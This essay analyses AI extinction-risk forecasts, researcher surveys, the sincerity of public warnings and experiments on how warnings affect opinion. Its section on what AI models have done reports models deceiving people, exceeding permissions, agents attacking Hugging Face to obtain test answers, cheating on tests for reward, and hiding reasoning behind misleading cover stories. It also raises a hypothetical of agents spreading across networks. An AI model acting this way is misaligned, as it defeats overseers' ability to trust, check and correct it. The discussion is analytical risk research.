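In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the same panel's median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed and, if so, a 25 per cent chance that this would happen by 2039. Together, these forecasts imply about a 20 per cent chance by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25). Hubinger's decade ends in 2036. For his figure of more than 10 per cent to fit these forecasts, AGI would have to kill everyone more than half the time, and do so almost immediately.

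So either he expects AI to advance much faster than the typical expert does, or he thinks AI could kill everyone before it meets the panel's demanding definition of AGI, which includes a limit on cost. In the same survey, 57.5 per cent of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

The experts may be underestimating how fast AI will progress. In an earlier round of the survey, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company heads. The median expert then gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. About a year later, in November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, with an unreleased version of the company's model,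 Claude. Experts in the spring 2026 survey expected that by the end of the year AI would reliably complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. An Anthropic model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

People who fear AI have also made some good forecasts. Epoch AI, a research group that Coefficient Giving funds, examined predictions for 2025 from forecasters, three-quarters of whom put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction above 10 per cent. Their median forecasts of AI's scores on tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. But forecasting test scores is very different from forecasting what a superintelligent system would do to people. Working inside a laboratory doesn't guarantee good judgement either. The writer Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement.

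Older surveys asked about extinction more directly. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and 1,321 of them gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median answer as 5 per cent and the mean as 16.2 per cent. The mean is higher because a few researchers gave very high answers. For example, five answers of 0, 1, 5, 15 and 60 per cent would have the same median and mean. A campaigner who quotes only the mean therefore overstates the typical researcher's estimate about threefold. Sceptics can also mislead readers by quoting only the median, which does not reflect the very high answers.

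Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey's framing. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that researchers answered four differently worded questions about such outcomes, with a median of 5 per cent for three of them and 10 per cent for the other. That is a good answer to the complaint about wording, but it doesn't show that the researchers had any reliable way of arriving at a number.

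University College London's survey of 4,260 AI researchers in summer 2024 seems to point the other way. It asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that "our survey suggests not". Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54 per cent saw more benefits than risks, 33 per cent thought them roughly equal and 9 per cent saw more risks. The full paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), argues that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate and draw attention to extreme promises and threats.

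The two surveys are compatible. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent, worry most about misinformation, and still expect AI to do more good than harm. Many people would consider a 5 per cent chance of extinction intolerable, so researchers with fairly low estimates may also want companies to slow down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. None of these results would justify telling the public that most AI researchers expect extinction.

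Estimates can vary greatly depending on who is asked and how the risk is defined. Before a public event on existential risk at Harvard, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5 per cent, about three times the researchers'. People who go to such an event are likely to be worried already. In a study published in June 2026 by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of risk from AI and judged 18 of them more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to democracy or privacy, so a very expensive cyberattack that killed nobody would count.

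### What AI models have done

Tests and incidents since 2025 leave little doubt that AI models sometimes deceive people and exceed their permissions. Anthropic's blackmail experiment used an artificial scenario, but OpenAI's agents carried out a real attack on Hugging Face. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the problems included deception and difficulty keeping to authorised tasks.

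Mills gives two reasons why such behaviour is hard to remove. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, so a model that finds a way to cheat earns the same reward as one that does the work. Researchers have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but her sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people checking it.

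This evidence supports the early steps of the argument for AI risk. Training can produce behaviour that developers did not want and cannot yet reliably prevent. Risto Uuk and colleagues had found the evidence for loss of control weak, partly because many of the experiments were contrived. The Hugging Face attack weakens that objection because nobody staged it.

The later steps have much less support. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a test, and people discovered and investigated the attack. To cause extinction, a system would need to be far more capable, pursue a harmful aim for a long time, and defeat people's efforts to stop it. Mills notes that even the unreleased models have not surpassed people in virtually every field. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes an essay by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures,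 which presents a hypothetical scenario in which agents earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Even if people did lose control of agents in this way, the result might fall well short of extinction.

A fall in the number of recorded deceptions would also be hard to interpret. Researchers can count only the deceptions they catch, so models might have become either safer or better at hiding. Christiano's point about models that recognise tests makes this a serious problem. But a campaigner who treats more incidents as proof of danger and fewer as proof of concealment has made the claim impossible to refute. Campaigners could avoid this by saying in advance what would lower their estimate of the risk, such as a reliable way to read a model's aims from its internal workings.

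### The sceptical case

The most systematic criticism of the academic case for AI risk is *AI going rogue?*, by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026). They searched two large scholarly databases in September 2024 and narrowed the 233 entries they found to 81 peer-reviewed papers. At least two of the three authors read each paper, looking for undefended assumptions.

Bareis and colleagues found bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of when AI would pass a point of no return. Many papers described AI as a rival to humans. Quite a few linked loss of control to consciousness or self-awareness, and one predicted that AI would develop motives as it became aware of its own mortality. Few considered the infrastructure, companies and politics that a dangerous system would depend on. Bareis and colleagues want researchers to spend less time on the worst imaginable outcome and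 more on the conditions it would require.

That is good advice for anyone who warns the public that AI will seize control: they should explain how it would keep its data centres running and why nobody would switch them off. The criticism about consciousness, though, does not affect the usual argument from safety researchers, because a system could resist shutdown without being aware of anything, just as a chess program can beat a person without awareness. Bareis and colleagues also excluded the books and blogs that, as they acknowledge, dominate the debate, and they searched before the incidents of 2025 and 2026. They show that much of the scholarly literature was weak in 2024, but the danger could still be real.

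Other sceptics dispute the danger itself. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, calls the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative", and does not believe that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. But people can understand values they don't share, and a superintelligent system might too.

Yann LeCun expects defences to keep up. In the interview that *Why They Disagree* analyses, he predicts that personal AI assistants will block manipulative AI much as spam filters block junk mail, and that breakthroughs will spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. People have handled many earlier technologies this way, but it works only if the defending systems are trustworthy and people can recover from the first serious failure.

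Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take AI's progress more seriously than many sceptics do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematical proofs, and on open-ended ones, such as running a country. They think AI's effects will be limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by what AI can do, and that society's resilience is the most neglected defence.

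If they are right, people will have time to notice problems and respond, and warnings of a takeover within three years are badly calibrated. But slow adoption gives less protection against a system that acts without permission. OpenAI's agents, for example, did not need Hugging Face to adopt them before they could break in.

*Why They Disagree* found that the two sides rarely disagree about current facts. Another alarming test result may therefore change few minds unless it bears on how fast AI will improve or what the consequences will be.

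### Three speakers

Suppose three people post videos about AI. Ana believes there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone this century and says that it may kill us. Ben also believes the chance is 10 per cent, but says that AI will kill us. Carla believes the chance is 95 per cent and says the same as Ben.

Ana passes on both sincerity and evidence. Her estimate of 10 per cent lies between the median and the mean in the 2023 survey of researchers, so it is defensible, though nobody can show that it is correct. She would help her audience more by giving the number and calling it a guess, because someone who put the risk at 1 per cent could say "may" just as well as someone who put it at 60.

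Ben fails on sincerity. A rule that meteorologists use to grade forecasts shows how badly. The penalty for a forecast is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. By Ben's own beliefs, his expected penalty for claiming certainty is

0.1 × (1 − 1)² + 0.9 × (1 − 0)² = 0.9

If he said 10 per cent, it would be

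0.1 × (0.1 − 1)² + 0.9 × (0.1 − 0)² = 0.09

Ben's overstatement makes his expected penalty ten times as large. His actual belief is as defensible as Ana's, but he never tells his audience what it is. On the trickery account, he has manipulated them even if AI one day kills everyone.

Carla also rounds up, but the difference hardly matters, because her expected penalty is 0.05 for "will" and 0.0475 for "95 per cent". She is sincere, and on the trickery account she manipulates nobody, but the evidence does not support her confidence. If her argument has five independent steps, she needs to be about 99 per cent sure of each, since 0.99⁵ is about 0.95. The experiments and incidents so far cannot justify that much confidence in the later steps.

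Carla might answer that disaster can happen in many ways and safety in only a few. Roman Yampolskiy, whose estimate is 99.9 per cent, argues that permanent safety would require extremely complex software to run without a single fatal error for a century or more. Even a 1 per cent risk each year adds up to about 63 per cent over a hundred years (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). But that calculation assumes that the yearly risk never falls, however much people learn. His argument shows that nobody can guarantee safety, but not that disaster is almost certain.

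The same standards apply to reassurances as to warnings. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists LeCun's estimate of the risk as below 0.01 per cent. Anyone that confident needs strong evidence against every route to disaster. An executive who privately puts the risk at 10 per cent and tells the press that AI is safe is as insincere as Ben. If Coxon is right about how senior people talk in private, some of them have misled the public by sounding too calm.

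## What the warnings do to public opinion

Exaggeration like Ben's misleads only the people who believe it. Critics expect the warnings to make audiences panic or forget about present harms, while campaigners hope they will lead to informed concern. Since 2024, a few researchers have shown people warnings about AI and measured the effects.

### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) reported the largest test in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. It used news headlines in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in all. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third had 4,800 Americans.

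Each treatment group read five headlines with their opening lines, about either existential threats from AI, immediate harms such as bias, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

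The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These shifts were about 6 or 7 per cent of the distance between the ends of the scale. When participants in the third experiment used a ten-point scale instead, the effect was too weak to distinguish from chance.

Readers of these headlines did not consistently worry less about present harms. In the first experiment, they rated AI as slightly more capable of causing them. In the second, readers rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, the only sign that the headlines distracted them from those harms. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions in advance, and with so many tests, a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop was just short of statistical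 significance, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. Every group in that experiment considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about biased software, but not against the separate argument that extinction talk takes up the limited time of parliaments and regulators. Participants answered straight after reading, so the experiments cannot show how long the change lasts or what effect years of such headlines would have.

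Headlines contain almost no argument, so people who became more worried after reading five of them were probably responding to the impression that reputable newspapers took the danger seriously. Relying on newspapers this way is often sensible, but it leaves readers exposed to anyone who can influence which headlines they see.

### An evening at Harvard

An audience at Harvard heard the argument at much greater length on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, of the university's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

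Kestin and Soares reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 answered the same anonymous survey before and after the event. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

The mean answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. The median rose from the range centred on 50 per cent to the next one, centred on 70, but this exaggerates the change because the median person had only to cross one boundary. How much answers changed depended heavily on how much people said they had already heard about the subject.

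| Had heard or read about the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

These groups are very small. Nine newcomers (60 per cent) moved up, and two experts (20 per cent) moved down. The audience was also unusual. Even before Soares spoke, 93 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because the talk did not convince them.

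The event had no control group, so nobody can say how many people would have changed their answers after an hour on another topic. Some may have raised their estimates because they sensed what the speaker wanted. Soares was the speaker and also one of the two people who reported how persuasive the evening had been.

Kestin and Soares interpret the shifts as people updating their beliefs, partly because those who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. But manipulation can make people more confident too. The larger shifts among newcomers don't settle the matter either, because new arguments should have more effect both on people who are learning and on people who are easily swayed.

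The direction of the change is more informative. People who learn about a subject usually move closer to the experts' views. Before the event, people at every level of familiarity gave similar estimates. Afterwards, those who had known less tended to give higher estimates. The newcomers had moved away from the experts, which looks more like susceptibility than learning. This is only a hint, because there were just ten experts, all of them self-described. A better test would send half the newcomers to hear a sceptic such as Yann LeCun. If their estimates fell and their confidence rose just as much, that would show that the choice of speaker matters more than the evidence.

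None of this makes the talk manipulative. Soares gave the reasons that convinced him and answered objections in front of the audience, which comes close to meeting Keith Dowding's conditions for honest persuasion. Yet the newcomers' confidence rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale in about an hour, on a question that divides leading scientists, so the talk may have left them more certain than the evidence justifies.

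### A "Doomsday" reading

Some critics blame the wording of public discussion about AI, such as verbs that make a machine sound like a person. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such wording affects how Americans see AI. Between January and May 2026, participants read seven or eight pages about either chatbot technology or recommendation systems. In one version of a passage, nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other, nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

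The difference in wording had little or no effect. When Hou and colleagues combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no difference on every measure except one, where it was inconclusive.

Another 97 participants read extracts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms from AI. Hou and colleagues included this condition, which they called "Doomsday", to check that a single sitting could change anyone's views. These readers came to think less well of AI's effect on society and became less confident that testing could make AI safe.

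A Bayes factor measures the strength of this evidence by how many times more probable the results are if the reading had an effect than if it had none. It was about 147,000 for views on AI's effect on society and 37 for views on safety testing. Views on whether AI would replace human workers, and on how much users and developers were to blame for harm, hardly changed.

The result was inconclusive for views on whether people might lose control of AI, the subject closest to the warnings. The surveys before and after the reading used different questions on that topic, which may have hidden a change. Hou and colleagues also compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers, so some of the shift could come from participants guessing what the researchers expected.

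The experiment suggests that the claims in a warning affect readers' opinions more than its verbs do. A campaigner who writes that an AI "wants" to survive may give readers a poor idea of how the system works, but the word probably adds little to the warning's persuasive effect. This is mildly reassuring, because people who respond to claims can also respond to corrections.

The result on safety testing is awkward for the many campaigners who ask governments to require tests before a company releases a new system. Readers who lose faith in testing might demand stricter tests, but they might also conclude that tests are pointless and only a ban would work. A campaign that wanted a ban could benefit from the second reaction without arguing for that conclusion.

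### When fear leads to action

Psychologists studied fear appeals, messages that describe a threat to change people's attitudes or behaviour, long before anyone used them about AI. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues combined the results of experiments from 1962 to 2014. The experiments came from 127 articles and involved more than 27,000 people, according to the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015). The team found that fear appeals usually changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction, and identified no circumstances in which they backfired. The appeals worked better when they recommended something people had to do only once. The effects were not especially large, as Pacific Standard's *Boo! Now, Do What I Say* pointed out.

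The Association for Psychological Science's *Do Scare Tactics Work?* notes that several earlier reviews found a positive effect, particularly when the message also told people what they could do, while others found no effect or a negative one.

Kim Witte's extended parallel process model is a possible explanation for such differences. People who meet a frightening message first judge whether the threat is serious and could affect them. If so, they judge whether they can do anything about it and whether that would work. Those who think they can act try to reduce the danger, while the rest try to reduce their fear by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated. A 2013 analysis of six studies supports this account. It found that threats had only a limited effect on people who felt unable to change anything, according to the University of Waterloo's *Fear Appeals in Health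 Communication Campaigns*.

Warnings about AI fit this model poorly, because a person who watches a video about superintelligence can't switch off a data centre the way a smoker can stop smoking. They can sign a petition or write to a politician, which is the kind of one-off action that fear appeals encourage best, but they may not believe it will help. Trippenbach and colleagues, who found that extinction ranked last in their message tests, argue that such warnings have not produced sustained public action.

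Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026. In the poll, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, and 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI, which is more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction was likely.

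"Don't care" is only one explanation. Some of these voters may feel helpless, and others may have ticked "likely" without thinking hard about it. People can also care about an issue without ranking it in their top two. But if voters expect extinction and still vote on the cost of living, they are not panicking in the sense that critics of the warnings usually mean.

This research cannot settle whether a fear appeal is manipulative. In these experiments, a message is effective if people do what it recommends, so a vivid but false warning about an imaginary disease could count as effective. A message that doesn't backfire can also still distress people, including those who follow its advice.

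### Understanding and alarm

To tell whether warnings inform people or only alarm them, researchers would have to measure understanding as well as worry. The three studies of AI warnings barely measure understanding. Hou and colleagues gave each participant a reading test and excluded anyone who scored below seven out of nine. This shows that the remaining participants had followed the text, but not that they came away with a more accurate picture of AI. In the Harvard study, participants rated their own familiarity with the subject, and the researchers did not check those ratings.

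The Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed American adults and scored their knowledge of AI. About three in five had moderate knowledge. Just under half could correctly assess AI's ability to deceive people, and fewer knew about its ability to act against being shut down. Those who scored highest were more likely to consider the risks a good reason not to develop expert-level or superhuman AI.

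The institute campaigns against superintelligence, and it decided what to count as knowledge. Campaign videos also often cover deception and resistance to shutdown, so a person who had watched many of them would score better and would probably worry more. The survey therefore can't show whether knowledge causes concern or the videos cause both. But it is evidence against the idea that only ignorant people are afraid, as is a YouGov survey from late 2024, described by MarketingProfs. In that survey, 49 per cent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it might end the human race, compared with 36 per cent of all adults.

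Researchers could learn more from a simple experiment that asks people, before and after a warning, to guess the median AI researcher's estimate of the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment, which was 5 per cent in the 2023 survey, and to give the best argument on the other side. An honest and informative warning should improve both answers, even if it frightens people. If viewers came away much more afraid and guessed 60 per cent, the warning would have misinformed them about expert opinion.

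### What the polls measure

In a Politico poll of 2,064 American adults in mid-September 2026, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. That includes 17 per cent who called this "almost certain", 20 per cent who saw a significant risk and 26 per cent who saw a moderate one (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Other polls produced quite different numbers because they asked different questions.

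| Poll in 2026 | What people agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, September | AI is almost certain to destroy humanity | 17% |
| The Argument, May and June | AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% |
| Politico, September | There is at least a moderate risk of it | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September | They are very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

A "moderate risk" can mean a one-in-two chance to one person and a one-in-fifty chance to another. "Concern" is vaguer, because it mixes how likely people think an outcome is with how bad it would be. Someone who sees a 2 per cent chance of extinction could reasonably be very concerned. The figure from Quinnipiac University's poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is therefore compatible with most of the public expecting to survive. In the same poll, 52 per cent were more worried about people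 using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own.

The 17 per cent of Americans who are roughly as sure of disaster as Carla are harder to explain away, because her 95 per cent estimate goes far beyond the evidence. If warnings convinced them, then some warnings have misled people. But a single poll can't show where they got the idea, and films about murderous robots are much older than effective altruism.

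YouGov has tracked how worried Americans are that AI could cause human extinction by repeatedly asking them the same question. In April 2023, soon after the pause letter, YouGov (2023) found that 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. The share fell to 43 per cent that November and 36 per cent at the end of 2024, then rose between March and June 2025.

By September 2026, liberals' and conservatives' answers had diverged. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent, while among conservatives it went from 45 per cent to 44.

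### Why people worry more

Advocacy can probably move opinion for a while. In 2023, after six years of tracking, the share of Britons who named AI as a top threat to human survival rose by 10 points, and YouGov (2023) connected this with headlines about the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. But millions of people also first tried ChatGPT in those months. In the United States, concern then fell by 10 points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, while the movement's funders were paying for new think tanks, fellowships and journalism. This suggests that money alone cannot make the public afraid.

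Many people have also formed a view of AI by using it or seeing how it affects work. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University found that Americans were using AI more and liking it less, and that seven in ten expected it to cut jobs. The share who thought it would do more harm than good in their daily lives had reached 55 per cent, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). At the end of September it was 53 per cent. All of the increase came before Jacob Coxon's posts, and their enormous publicity did not add to it.

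Young adults show the same pattern. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) links their growing concern to fear for their jobs. Gallup (2026) found that the share of people aged 18 to 29 with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30 to 20 per cent in a year. Neither result is about extinction, but people who already expect AI to take their jobs may find it easier to believe that it will do something worse.

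Company leaders probably influence public opinion too. About half the respondents to the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction mean it, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. The marketing theory has therefore not persuaded most of the public. Yet 74 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in those leaders. The two results are consistent if people pay more attention to a distrusted executive when he speaks against his own product.

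Polls cannot separate the effect of these statements from the effect of the events around them. Politico polled Americans between September 13 and 15, within a week of Coxon's resignation and while Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk were calling for a slowdown. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier. An honest account of that attack would worry many people on its own, though campaigners also helped spread the news.

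Most people learn about these warnings from the media, but there is less research on the coverage than argument about it. Hoes and Gilardi cite a study of British headlines as evidence that alarmist coverage of AI often takes up existential themes. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study from 2022, experts complained that the dominant stories about AI distract people from what the technology can currently do. One said that vivid stories in books by Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark make existential risk easy to talk about, but that this does not make it the greatest risk. The study collected experts' opinions about the public and did not test what the public understood. To find out whether coverage drives fear, researchers would have to compare the two month by month.

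The administration's attacks on effective altruism may also have affected public opinion. Nolan and Forlini wrote that anti-AI sentiment seemed to have grown since officials began denouncing the movement, and cited the 63 per cent figure. But the poll cannot show a rise after the attacks, because it measured opinion only once and began the day before President Trump called the danger a hoax.

The split between liberals and conservatives is better evidence that politics matters. In June 2025, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. That October, the website Clearer Thinking found that political views had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns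 are rising quickly* (2026) reported that by late September 2026, 53 per cent of Democrats but only 29 per cent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

These surveys asked different questions, so the gap may have opened more gradually than it appears. But Republicans and Democrats have read about the same experiments and the same attack on Hugging Face. If they now draw different conclusions, many are probably taking cues from politicians they trust or dislike. Trump's calling the danger a hoax is no better a reason for Republicans to dismiss it than for Democrats to believe in it. Pollsters could date the split more exactly by repeating one question every month, but Our World in Data notes that comparable long-running surveys about AI are rare.
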